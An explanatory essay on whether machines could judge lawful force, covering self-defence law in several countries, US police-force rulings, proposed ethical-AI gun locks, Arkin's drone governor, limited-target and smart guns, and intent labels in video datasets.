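# Can machines judge whether the use of force is lawful?

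## What makes the use of force lawful

Self-defence is a justification, meaning a legal ground on which a person may use force against someone else, and in the gravest cases kill them, without committing a crime. Other justifications cover defending a third person and making a lawful arrest. People have always decided whether a justification applies. Whoever holds the weapon decides first, often within a second or two, and police, prosecutors, judges and jurors review the decision later. Engineers have now built programs that look for weapons in video and others that predict verdicts. Armed forces want help recognising an enemy who is about to fire, and at least one inventor has proposed a gun that cannot fire at certain kinds of target. How far these technologies can go depends on whether a machine can tell lawful force from unlawful force, which in turn depends on what the legal test contains.

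A few seconds of silent security footage might show a man in a car park, arm straight out, pointing a pistol at a second man about three metres away. The second man has one hand raised, and a parked van hides his other hand. Nobody fires before the footage ends.

The gunman may be a robber who wants the second man's car keys, in which case he is an attacker and pointing the gun is itself a crime. He may have been loading his shopping when the second man came at him with a knife, which is still in the second man's hidden hand. In that case he is defending himself. He may be defending a stranger, a woman lying behind the van, whom the second man was kicking until he saw the gun. Or he may be a plain-clothes police officer whose badge is on the side of his belt facing away from the camera, and the second man may be the suspect in a shooting that morning.

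The image is identical in all four cases. The legal answer depends on a wish, a knife, a woman on the ground or a badge, none of which is in the frame. The last three cases also fall under different defences. *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists self-defence, defence of another and lawful arrest separately. A longer clip would settle some of this and a camera on the other side of the van would settle more, but neither would record the wish.

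### The elements of self-defence

Legal systems define self-defence using similar elements but disagree about several of them. In the United States, each state has its own criminal law, but many legislatures have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a template written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Code's rule on self-protection, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, a person may use force when he "believes that such force is immediately necessary" to protect himself against another person's unlawful force "on the present occasion". In England and Wales, the courts developed the defence, and Parliament restated much of it in section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*. According to the Act's official notes, the section explains the older test without changing it.

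The first requirement for self-defence is that the attack be unlawful. If the gunman in the car park is an officer making a lawful arrest, the second man has no right to use the knife. Under the Code, he has no such right even if the arrest is unlawful, as long as he knows that a peace officer is making it. Because the lawfulness of one man's force depends on the lawfulness of the other's, the two have to be judged together.

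The threat must also be close in time. American courts usually look for an imminent attack, meaning one that is about to happen or already under way. The Code applies the urgency to the defence, which must be "immediately necessary", so a captive with no later chance to act might lawfully strike before the attack is due. A woman who kills a violent partner between assaults is a hard case under either wording, and reformers have proposed amending the Code for such cases. In English law, a pre-emptive act is lawful if the defender honestly believed that an attack was imminent, according to a guide for clients by the solicitors JD Spicer Zeb. Force used after the danger has ended is retaliation.

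Necessity means that nothing milder would have stopped the attack. Running away is the obvious milder course, and legal systems differ on whether it is required. Under the Code, a person may not use deadly force if he knows that he can avoid doing so "with complete safety" by retreating, by handing over property to someone who claims a right to it, or by giving up an action that he has no duty to take. He need not retreat from his home or workplace unless he started the fight or, at work, knows that the attacker works there too. The duty applies only to deadly force. In the commentary on its own version of the rule, the Hawaii State Legislature concedes that the Code may seem to favour cowardice, but answers that a criminal code should prevent death wherever possible.

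England imposes no duty to retreat. Jurors treat a chance to retreat as one factor in deciding whether the force was reasonable. German law is more generous to the defender. T. Markus Funk reports in *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn From Germany's Value-Explicit Approach To Self-Defense* that it requires retreat only in certain circumstances, and German lawyers speak of a right not to yield to injustice. If the gunman knew he had an open exit behind him and fired at the man with the knife, the shot might be a crime in Hawaii, a question for the jury in England and lawful in Germany.

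Necessary force must also be proportionate. The Code permits deadly force only to protect against death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or forced sexual intercourse. English law leaves more to the jury. According to an Oxford University Press (2018) update to a criminal-law textbook, the Court of Appeal said in *Ray* (2017) that jurors must first establish the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be, and then decide whether the degree of force was reasonable in those circumstances. Disproportionate force is never reasonable, except in some cases where a householder faces a trespasser. The householder loses the defence automatically only if the force was *grossly* disproportionate; otherwise, the jury must decide whether it was reasonable. Jurors must also allow for the possibility that a person under attack may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" what he needs to do.

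German courts once rejected this kind of weighing. Funk retells a case from the 1920s in which a farmer found thieves in his orchard, could not catch them as they ran off with a bag of fruit, and shot one, seriously wounding him. The German Supreme Court held that he had acted lawfully, because a shot was the only way to keep the fruit. Modern German law withholds the defence where attack and response are grossly out of proportion, but it still does not require a strict balance of harm against harm. Scholars disagree as widely as courts do, and video evidence could not settle their disagreement. On Funk's account, the legal theorist Fiona Leverick would permit deadly force only against a threat of death, and so not against rape, while Robert Schopp would permit it to prevent a theft if nothing else would.

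A defender may also have the facts wrong. Suppose the hidden hand in the car park held a phone. In England the gunman can still claim self-defence if he genuinely believed he saw a knife, even if the mistake was unreasonable. The unreasonableness of his belief counts against him only as evidence that he did not really hold it, but he cannot rely on a mistake caused by voluntary drunkenness. The Code also starts with what the person actually believed, though section 3.09 allows a conviction for an offence of recklessness or negligence if he was reckless or negligent in forming that belief. Many American courts are stricter. Saylor Academy's open textbook lists an "objectively reasonable fear" among the usual elements of self-defence, so the gunman needs a belief that a sensible person in his position could have held. German law requires a real attack for self-defence, so the court would deal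 with his mistake under separate rules.

According to the law firm MTR Legal's *Concept and Legal Classification of Self-Defense*, German law also requires the defender to know of the attack and mean to repel it. Someone who acts purely out of anger or revenge can be criminally liable even though the attack was real.

The remaining element, the rule on initial aggressors, depends on how the fight began. The Code bars deadly force to anyone who provoked the encounter "with the purpose of causing death or serious bodily injury". A lesser aggressor can regain the right. In an example from Lumen Learning, another open textbook, Patty slaps Paige and Paige responds with a knife, so Patty may use deadly force to save herself. In some places an aggressor can also regain the right by withdrawing and making the withdrawal known. The UNC School of Government's *self-defense flow chart* reduces self-defense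 to five yes-or-no questions, including whether the defendant was at fault, whether he acted with murderous intent, and whether he withdrew and gave notice. A programmer could code the chart in an afternoon, but someone would still have to answer the questions.

### Offence, justification and blame

German criminal lawyers assess an act in three stages, in a fixed order. They first ask whether the person's conduct met the definition of an offence, including the intent it requires. If so, they ask whether a justification made the act lawful. If no justification applies, they ask whether the state can blame this particular person.

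If a shot kills the second man in the car park, the answer at the first stage is yes whether the gunman is a robber or a defender, because he intentionally killed a human being. The two cases differ at the second stage, where the defender's act is lawful. The third stage concerns people who acted unlawfully but escape punishment: a child under fourteen, someone whose severe mental disorder kept him from understanding that the act was wrong, or a defender who went too far out of confusion, fear or fright.

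The order of the stages has practical effects. A man in a psychotic state attacks unlawfully even though no court will blame him, so his target may fight back. Justified force is lawful, so nobody has a right of self-defence against it. The order also matters for machine design. A machine that perfectly detected the intent to shoot would flag both a robber and a defender. They differ in their purpose and in the facts that gave rise to it, which are both considered at the second stage.

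English and American lawyers draw the same distinctions less strictly. In England, a man who shot someone holding a knife and a man who shot someone after mistaking a phone for a knife can both be acquitted on grounds of self-defence, so the verdict alone does not show whether there was an attack. Verdicts used to train a program have the same ambiguity.

### The police standard in the United States

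In the United States, force used by police is subject to a second legal test besides the criminal law. Someone an officer has hurt, or the family of someone an officer has killed, can sue for damages under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures. The Supreme Court counts shooting a suspect as a seizure. Its decisions on what is reasonable do not determine whether the officer committed a crime, but they are the most developed body of law on force by officials, and they include rulings on how much of an encounter a judge must consider.

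The Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose from a house burglary in Memphis. An officer, Elton Hymon, found Edward Garner crouching at a fence behind the house. He could see Garner's face and hands by flashlight and was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. When Garner began to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. A Tennessee statute allowed the shooting. The Court held the statute unconstitutional as applied to unarmed, nondangerous suspects. Under its ruling, an officer may use deadly force to stop an escape only if he has probable cause (solid factual grounds) to believe that the suspect might well kill or badly injure someone. He must also give a warning where feasible.

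Tennessee relied on an old common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon. The Court replied that the rule dated from a time when deadly force meant a hand-to-hand struggle, and that handguns, which kill at a distance, had changed its meaning. The state and the city of Memphis also objected that officers would have to make split-second evaluations of unknowable facts. The Court did not deny the difficulty, but pointed out that police already make equally hard judgements and that states with a rule like the one it was adopting had shown no sign of struggling to apply it.

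Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court told the lower courts to judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and without regard to the officers' own intent or motive. Police Magazine quotes the factors that carry most weight: how severe the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a convenience store for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham left in, though nothing had happened in the store. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's explanation and threw Graham headfirst into a police car. He was left with a broken foot.

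The officer's motive, which is the hardest thing for a camera to record, therefore doesn't matter, except that ill will may bear on whether to believe his account. What he knew when he acted matters instead. FLETC's *Part II*, a text from the US federal centres that train police, explains that the bar on hindsight applies both for and against the officer. If Connor acted before he learned that nothing had happened in the store, that fact cannot count against him, and a violent criminal record that he discovered the next day could not have counted for him. The same text quotes the Court's warning that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application", which suggests that it would be hard to program.

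The most recent of the three decisions, *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), concerns how much of an encounter a court must consider. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots inside without being able to see in. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or as innocent.

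Her example was an earlier case, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which officers shot a driver whose car had come almost to a standstill. He had fled for five minutes, at speeds that sometimes passed 100 miles an hour, and was still spinning his wheels, so the standstill looked like a pause in the chase, though seen alone it would have suggested that the chase was over. The justices sent Barnes's case back to the lower courts and left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him, which is the police counterpart of the rule on initial aggressors. Four of them added, in a concurrence by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, that an officer has no safe choice when a suspect drives off, because letting him go, chasing him, shooting at the tyres and grabbing the car can each get someone killed. Under the main holding, a program that judges a shooting from a two-second clip is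 in effect applying the rule the Court rejected.

### What a machine would have to know

These tests depend on facts that a sensor could record, on what somebody believed or wanted, and on decisions about how much risk or harm is acceptable. Most parts of the tests involve all three.

| Element | Visible fact | Mental state | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attack | A blow, a drawn weapon, a uniform | Whether the other person means harm; whether the defender knows that he is facing an arrest | Little, once the facts are known |
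| Imminence | Distance, speed, position of the hands, whether the attack has stopped | What the attacker is about to do | How close in time is close enough |
| Necessity | Exits, barriers, people who could help | Whether the defender knew of a safe way out | How much risk he must accept before using force |
| Proportionality | Weapons, injuries, numbers on each side | What harm the defender expected | Which harms justify killing |
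| Belief | What was in view from where the defender stood | What he actually believed | What a sensible person could have believed |
| Initial aggressor | Who struck first, who backed away | The purpose of the provocation | What counts as provocation |
| US police standard | The suspect's conduct, warnings, earlier events | What the officer knew | How to weigh the suspect's life against public safety |

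Cases vary widely in how much they depend on each column. In an easy case, a man walks through a shopping centre shooting at people who are running away and not attacking anyone. Only a far-fetched story could make those shots lawful under any legal system described here, so the visible facts are nearly enough to settle the case. The case becomes harder when a security guard draws a pistol and fires back. A still image would show two men with guns, and a viewer would need to know what happened in the preceding half-minute to tell them apart.

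Self-defence is hard to judge when each side can claim to fear the other. In August 2020 Kyle Rittenhouse, then seventeen, shot three men during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and killed two of them. Prosecutors argued that he had provoked the attacks by running around with a gun. Funk explains that this was not enough under Wisconsin law, because the provoking conduct had to be unlawful as well as likely to make others attack, and the prosecutors never told the jury what had been unlawful about it. The jury acquitted him. In Florida in 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood-watch captain, went after the unarmed teenager Trayvon Martin and shot him dead in the scuffle that followed. The jury rejected the argument that Zimmerman had started the fight and acquitted him. People who agree on every movement in those encounters still disagree about who was defending himself, because they dispute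 each person's purpose and what the law should count as provocation. Video can help a great deal where it captures the approach as well as the shot. The killing of Ahmaud Arbery in Georgia in 2020 was on video, and the jury rejected Travis McMichael's claim of self-defence.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as clips into "lawful" and "unlawful". It learns from examples that people have labelled with answers, so its answer about the knife behind the van can be no more reliable than theirs. A false positive is lawful or harmless conduct that the machine classes as unlawful or threatening. Officer Connor made the same error when he saw Dethorne Graham hurry out of a shop. A false negative is unlawful or threatening conduct that the machine classes as lawful or harmless, as when it classes the robber in the car park as a defender. The share of alarms that are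 false depends partly on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among all the events the machine processes. Where attacks are very rare, even an accurate classifier can raise most of its alarms over people who have done nothing wrong.

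## Writing the legal test as rules: guns that lock themselves

A programmer can write a moral or legal test as rules and have a program reason from them, instead of training a classifier on examples. Anyone who disputes the program's answer can then look for the rule or stated fact that produced it. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposed having such a program control guns, so that a gun would lock whenever firing it would be wrong.

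The three researchers, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, imagine how the 2019 attack on a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, would have gone with their AI. The gunman drives to the shop with an assault rifle in his car. The AI has a record of the rifle and of the few purposes and places for which anyone may use it. When he tries to ready the rifle in the car park, the AI rules out self-defence and locks it. It has already alerted the Texas Rangers, a state police force. If the man carries on with a knife, the Rangers may shoot him. An AI also controls their guns, but doesn't lock them, because killing him would save the people he is attacking.

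Ruling out self-defence involves every element of the legal test, but this story covers it in one clause. Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain how the AI would rule out self-defence in a car park, though they describe the reasoning that follows in enough detail to check.

### The doctrine of double effect

Their rules come from the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy for acts that have both good and bad results. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it could shorten his life, but may not give the same dose in order to kill him. Philosophers have long used the doctrine to justify self-defence and just wars. Two of the three researchers had already turned it into formal logic: Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out the conditions that the gun proposal repeats. An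 action complies with the doctrine if it meets all of them:

- C1: The action is not forbidden, on a ranking of actions that the program already holds.
- C2: The good effects outweigh the bad by more than some positive amount, written γ.
- C3a: The person acting intends only the good effects.
- C3b: The person intends none of the bad effects.
- C4: The bad effects are not the means of achieving the good ones.
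- C5: If there are bad effects, the person would rather not be in the situation and not have to act. In other words, the action is unavoidable.

C2 resembles proportionality and C5 resembles necessity, but nothing in the list corresponds to imminence, reasonable belief or the rule on initial aggressors. C3b is stricter than the law. A jury can acquit a defender who deliberately killed an attacker because nothing less would have stopped him, but the defender satisfies C3b only if he meant to stop the attacker and accepted the death as a consequence of doing so.

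C2 also needs numbers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their rules on a runaway trolley heading for two people, which the agent can divert onto a side track where it will kill one. They gave each death a value of −1 and set γ at 0.5. Diverting the trolley prevents two deaths and causes one, for a net gain of 1, which exceeds γ, so it passes. Someone who kills a lone attacker to save his own life prevents one death and causes one. His net gain is 0, so he fails, because γ must be positive. To let him pass, somebody has to value an attacker's life below a victim's. Somebody also has to assign values to rape and kidnapping, since the Model Penal Code permits deadly force against them. Bringsjord and colleagues do not give the values behind their gun simulations, but their police example sets four lives against one, which avoids the difficulty.

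The 2017 paper tests C4 by deletion. To decide whether harming someone is a means to a good effect, the program deletes every fact that mentions him and checks whether the good effect still happens. If the agent stops the trolley by pushing a man in front of it, deleting the man leaves the trolley running, so his death was a means and the push fails the test. If the man was standing on the side track, deleting him makes no difference, so diverting the trolley passes. The test also gives a sensible answer for a gunman. With him deleted, nobody threatens his victims, so his death counts as a side effect and the Rangers may shoot. But this answer depends on the stored facts already identifying him as the source of the danger.

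Neither paper includes C5 in the working program. Checking it would require reasoning about what the person would have preferred or could have done instead, which the researchers call computationally hard and leave for later. The program therefore does not check whether a defender could have walked away.

### The two simulations

A program that reasons about what people know and intend needs a special logic. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a murder case in which an investigator knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the investigator does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic lets the program swap "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the investigator does know this, which contradicts the facts of the case. The researchers use a logic with separate operators for knowing, believing, desiring, intending and being obliged, and a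 theorem prover called ShadowProver that blocks such swaps.

The prover also needs a statement of why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that to kill someone is to cut off any chance he has of reaching his future goals. They then define what it means for one person, x, to prevent another, y, from achieving a goal by performing an action:

1. x knows that y desires the goal and intends to achieve it.
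2. x knows that y intends to do something that will achieve it, unless x blocks it.
3. x knows that x's own action will block it.
4. x performs the action.

At the Walmart, x would be the gunman and y a shopper whose goal might be just to get home. Another rule forbids x from preventing y from achieving that goal unless the doctrine of double effect overrides the ban.

In the first simulation, the prover derived the ban and could not prove an override, so the gun had to lock. In the second, it proved that the doctrine allowed a human to kill the gunman to save four police officers, so the gun had to stay unlocked. On an Apple laptop, without any hand-tuning, the first proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds. Both simulations ran on a small set of facts that the researchers supplied. (The 2017 trolley case took 39 formulae.) The simulations show that the rules produce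 the intended answers from those facts, but they do not test whether a machine could obtain the facts.

### The same proof in a disputed fight

In the car park from the previous section, suppose that the second man does have a knife and that each man blames the other. The gunman says that the second man came at him with it. The second man says that the gunman demanded his car keys at gunpoint and that he drew the knife to defend himself. The prover from the first simulation would need these premises:

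| Premise | El Paso simulation | If the gunman is defending himself | If the gunman is a robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shot would end the other person's goals | True | True | True |
| The other person is innocent | True | False | True |
| The shooter intends to save a life | No proof | True | False |
| The shot is unavoidable (C5) | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The first premise holds on every account, because everyone has plans and shooting people stops them from carrying those plans out. The definition of prevention does not require the goal to be decent, so knocking a knife out of an attacker's hand also counts as preventing him from achieving a goal.

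The second and third premises fail. A camera facing the two men would record the same picture whichever of them was telling the truth, so the program could prove neither that the second man is innocent nor that the gunman means to save his own life. The result depends on how the ban is worded, and Bringsjord and colleagues word it in two ways. In one passage it protects "an innocent person". The prover cannot derive that ban, so the gun stays unlocked, even for the robber. In another passage the ban protects any human. The prover then derives it easily but cannot prove an override, so it locks the gun, even for a defender being attacked with a knife.

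Somebody could enter the missing intention by hand. The formal version of C3a requires a proof that the person intends at least one good effect, while C3b is met as long as there is no proof that he intends a bad one. A robber would therefore meet both conditions if the stored facts included a wish to protect himself and nothing about the car keys.

### Where the intention would come from

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their AI needs this information. They say it should be able to come to know or believe, at any time, what any human intends and whether the act is forbidden. They do not explain how it would learn a person's intentions.

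The 2017 paper applies almost the same list to robots. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain why intention has to be a separate input by describing two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference. Engineers can check compliance in a robot whose internal goals are open to inspection. If a system merely takes in information and produces actions, the researchers write, compliance is "impossible to verify", and asking the system about its intentions means relying on its honesty. By that standard, nobody can verify the compliance of a human with a gun, so the 2021 list, which replaces the robot with a human, has the same problem.

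The trolley simulation did have a rule for inferring intentions. The rule is that an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it has the obligation, believes that it has it and knows that it is in the relevant situation. This is reasonable for a robot built to do its duty, but it is a poor guide to the intentions of a person, who may know that he ought not to shoot anyone and still intend to.

According to The Next Web's news article *Researchers propose 'ethically correct AI' for smart guns* (2021), engineers would train the AI to recognise the intent behind an action, but neither simulation includes such training. Even if another program could estimate intent from video, its output would be a probability, and according to the 2017 paper, the logic cannot handle uncertainty.

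### Smuggled guns, hackers and unjust laws

Bringsjord and colleagues answer three objections. One is that criminals might use guns without the AI, as the *Charlie Hebdo* attackers in Paris would have done with rifles that came from Slovakia. The researchers reply that the AI need not be inside the gun. In a city full of sensors, other AIs could have spotted the two brothers on their way to the magazine's offices and obstructed them. Such a system might lock doors, stop lifts, change traffic lights and alert the police, according to The Next Web. This answers the objection about smuggled guns. It also answers the objection in *Researchers Want To Equip Smart Guns With "Ethical AI"*, an article on the American gun-rights site Bearing Arms, that the country already has 400 million privately owned guns and that people can make rifles with a 3D printer. But it makes the original problem bigger,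 because the AI would have to judge the intentions of everyone in the street as well as those of people holding guns fitted with the AI.

To prevent hacking, the researchers propose building the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they admit that the problem needs longer discussion. Fixed hardware could protect the rules, but an attacker can still mislead the system about the facts by putting tape over a lens.

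The third question is why the AI should enforce ethics and not simply the law. The choice matters little to the software. The researchers follow the seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz in treating legal duties as the weakest kind of moral duty, so the same program could run on legal rules alone. They also want the AI to act rightly where local law departs wildly from what they call standard Western ethical theories. That is an attractive reason if local law permits massacres, but in ordinary cases the disagreement is between respectable legal systems. Germany and Hawaii, for example, have different rules on retreat, and the doctrine of double effect does not determine which the gun should follow.

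### The abused partner

Bearing Arms also raises the case of an abused partner who picks up a gun in self-defence. A lock might stop an abuser from shooting her, but it is unclear how it would determine who had started the fight or whether she needed the gun. Even The Next Web, which favours the proposal, concedes that it takes "a leap of faith" to think an AI could distinguish home invasion from domestic violence.

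Suppose a man who has beaten his partner for years is coming towards her across the kitchen with empty hands. She takes a pistol from a drawer and aims at him. The sensors record an armed woman and an unarmed man. Her shot would end his goals, so the ban applies unless the AI can prove an override. If he was going to kill her, C2 compares one death with one death, and she fails at the trolley values. If he was going to fracture her skull, the comparison is worse for her, although the Model Penal Code permits deadly force against serious bodily harm. C3a also requires a proof that she means to protect herself, and the pistol locks without one.

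Under the proposal, the AI's stored facts can include anything it has learned, such as earlier emergency calls or hospital visits. Such a record would show that the man is dangerous but not what he is about to do, and it would be the same if she were aiming at him while he slept. The AI would also lock his gun, which protects her if he relies on a gun. If he is stronger than she is and relies on his fists, locking both guns leaves him with the advantage. An AI outside the gun could call the police, but they would need minutes to arrive. The proposal can protect her only if something else has already established who is attacking whom.

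Bearing Arms raises a similar worry about an armed citizen who sees a man aiming a rifle at someone in a car park and draws a pistol to stop him. The rules handle this case better because none of the conditions requires the user to be a police officer, so a citizen could meet them as easily as a Texas Ranger. But the pistol's camera, which points wherever the pistol does, would have to detect the threat he has seen.

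### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues demonstrated an earlier rule-based check on lethal force, an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. The US Army funded the work. The governor, named after the device that kept a steam engine within safe speeds, sits between the software that decides to attack and the parts of the aircraft that carry out the attack, and it can block any lethal command.

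The system works in three steps. A first module turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as that the target is an enemy convoy or that it is close to a hospital. A second module compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and a single match blocks the attack. At least one obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, must also apply for the drone to fire. A third module then searches for the combination of weapon and release point likely to do least harm to bystanders, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great for the target's military importance.

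In one test, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, and allowed the strike even though the people in the taxi might die.

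The governor doesn't have to judge the shooter's intention, because the shooter is a machine whose goals its designers have set. Its refusals also don't leave a person unable to defend himself. Arkin thinks a robot has no need to plead self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own survival. An unnecessary refusal therefore means the mission misses a target, although soldiers who were counting on the attack could die. Caution does less harm here than it would for a person being attacked with a knife. If the system's confidence that it has identified the target is below a threshold set for the mission, it may not attack, but it can manoeuvre for a better view.

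Arkin and his colleagues assumed that sensors could eventually be used to distinguish fighters from civilians in the confusion of battle, and they invented the figures for weapon effects. Arkin later told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use the design.

### Limited-target firearms

Zaid Al-Ali's proposal requires much less of the machine. His *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, March 2026), written after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, describes a "limited-target firearm", a gun that cannot fire at prohibited categories of target. The software can block a shot, but it never chooses a target or pulls the trigger, and Al-Ali would have it block only shots at manifestly unlawful targets. He wants to prevent both school shootings and the killing of civilians in war. In his main example, a panicking soldier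 tries to fire at a shadow, and the rifle locks because the software recognises a child. The soldier never meant to kill a child, so he is unlikely to draw a sidearm and shoot.

This removes the shooter's intention from the question. For a gun that blocks shots at children, the software only has to establish whether the gun is aimed at a child, which is largely visible, and lawful exceptions are rare. The narrower rule also covers a case that double effect handles badly, because the soldier meets C3a and C3b if he means to stop an enemy and intends no harm to any child, even when he is about to kill one.

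A rule this narrow would miss some unlawful shootings. A gun that blocked only shots at children would have fired normally at the adult shoppers in El Paso. If legislators added all civilians to the list, the software would have to tell a civilian from a fighter in ordinary clothes, which may again depend on what the person is about to do.

Al-Ali says the technology is within reach, citing precision-guided firearms and military fire-control systems. These mostly help users track and hit a target they have already picked, which is easier than working out who the target is. Al-Ali names no working prototype. He accepts that the software will sometimes misidentify people because of their height or posture, poor lighting or an obstructed view. He argues that the guns should be judged by whether they reduce harm overall.

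Other designs narrow the question further. A US patent of February 2026, reproduced in Gun Claims' *Systems and methods for restricting a firearm to less lethal shooting* (2026), covers a gun that uses a camera to find a target, measures the target's height and sets a line at or below a fixed percentage of that height. The gun fires only if the bullet will land in an approved region below the line. The software does not need to identify the target or assess anyone's intentions. But a bullet in the thigh can still kill, and the gun would block a shot to the chest even where the law allows one.

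Al-Ali's rule can give the wrong answer even when the software recognises its target perfectly. Suppose a fifteen-year-old is walking down a school corridor, firing a rifle into the classrooms. A police officer with a limited-target rifle takes aim, the software recognises a child, and the rifle locks. This is a false positive. The officer's shot would have been lawful, because an attack can be unlawful even when the attacker is too young to be punished.

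The narrow rule could include an exception for armed children, but the software would then have to tell a rifle from a toy, and a boy about to fire from one putting his rifle down. Both distinctions are part of judging whether a threat is imminent, which the rule was meant to avoid.

If a limited-target gun locks whenever a child is in view, an officer can't use it against a hostage-taker who stays among children. If it locks only when a child is in the bullet's path, the officer may have a shot, and the patent's method of predicting where a bullet will land suggests how to design such a lock. But children move, and a bullet can pass through one person and hit another. The designer has to decide how wide a margin to leave around the predicted path, and a margin wide enough to be safe may rule out the only shot that would end the siege.

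### When the system is unsure

Al-Ali does not say what the gun should do when the software cannot determine whether a figure is a child. Designers can make the gun fail locked, so that it will not fire when its check breaks down or gives no clear result, or fail unlocked, so that it can still fire in those cases.

One gun that stays locked when its system fails is already on sale, though its check is much simpler than a legal test. Biofire, a company in Colorado, sells a pistol that recognises its owner by fingerprint or face. It is the first and only handgun of its kind approved for sale in Maryland, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Annual Report on Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025). In WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition*, Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, describes his idea as a gun that is "always locked by default". He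 accepts that it would not have prevented the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, that first got him thinking about gun safety. The trigger works through an electronic switch, so the gun cannot fire without power, according to Electropages' *Can Biofire's Biometric Smart Gun Prevent Unauthorised Use of Firearms?* (2023). TechCentral reported that a prototype twice failed to fire in front of journalists. Kloepfer blamed prototype mechanical parts, not the recognition system.

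American federal agencies chose the opposite for police. The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) sets out what they would want from a pistol that works only for authorised officers. If the security device malfunctions, the pistol must default to a state in which it can fire. It must also let the user fire if it detects an attempt to jam it, and must not add any time to drawing and firing.

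The ban on delay would exclude the lock that Bringsjord and colleagues simulated. Their prover took three seconds to establish that the police could shoot, but Roberto Felix fired into Ashtian Barnes's car two seconds after jumping onto it. Faster computers would help, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that no procedure can settle every question in a logic of this kind. Some proofs might therefore never finish, and the gun has to be either locked or unlocked while the prover is working.

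The police specifications deal with devices that break. A limited-target gun would also have to deal with uncertainty, because its software could be working normally and still be only 60 per cent confident that it had found a child. If the gun locks at that level of confidence, dusk or a raincoat could disable a soldier's rifle while an adult enemy is shooting at him. If it stays unlocked, a man who wants to shoot children can smear mud on the lens to make the software unsure. The police rule on jamming has a similar weakness, because a thief with a jammer might be able to fire a stolen pistol.

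The better choice depends on the likely danger. For a pistol in a bedside drawer, that may be a child who finds it. WHYY reports that children in the United States fired more than 320 unintentional shots in 2022, killing 145 people. Failing locked makes sense there, though it would stop an owner from firing the gun in an emergency if the battery were flat. An officer on patrol is more likely to need the gun at once, which favours failing unlocked. In the home of the abused partner, a lock that fails unlocked lets her stop an attack or lets him shoot her, depending on who reaches the drawer first.

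## Labelling intent in training data

Some of the gun locks in the previous section required information about the shooter's intention, and others were designed to work without it. A classifier might supply that information if it could learn from thousands of correctly labelled clips. But someone has to label the clips, and there is nothing to check a label of intent against.

An annotator who labels weapons can check his work. If he mistakes a phone for a pistol, he may find the error by looking at a sharper frame or footage from a second camera. An annotator who labels intent in the car park clip has to guess whether the gunman wants the second man's keys or wants him to drop a knife, and he can't check that guess against footage from any camera.

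People who build datasets therefore need a substitute for the correct answer. They can ask viewers what they think they saw, or ask the people who were in the fight. They can film actors who are given a motive, or write invented cases that state the motive. They can also use court verdicts, though these have problems too.

### What the public video datasets contain

Researchers built the main public collections of violent video for the simpler task of detecting violence. One of the most widely used is UCF-Crime, which Sultani and colleagues released in 2018. They searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages and collected 1,900 surveillance videos, about 128 hours in all, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection* (2020). Half show nothing unusual, and the other half show 13 kinds of event, which *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) lists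 as abuse, arrest, arson, assault, road accidents, burglary, explosions, fighting, robbery, shooting, stealing, shoplifting and vandalism.

None of the 13 labels is defence. A video could be labelled "shooting" whether a robber shoots a shopkeeper or the shopkeeper shoots the robber, and a fight gets the same label however it began. Arrest, which is often lawful, is listed as an anomaly alongside arson and assault. The search method may also have let uploaders influence the labels, since a search for "robbery" finds videos that somebody has called a robbery.

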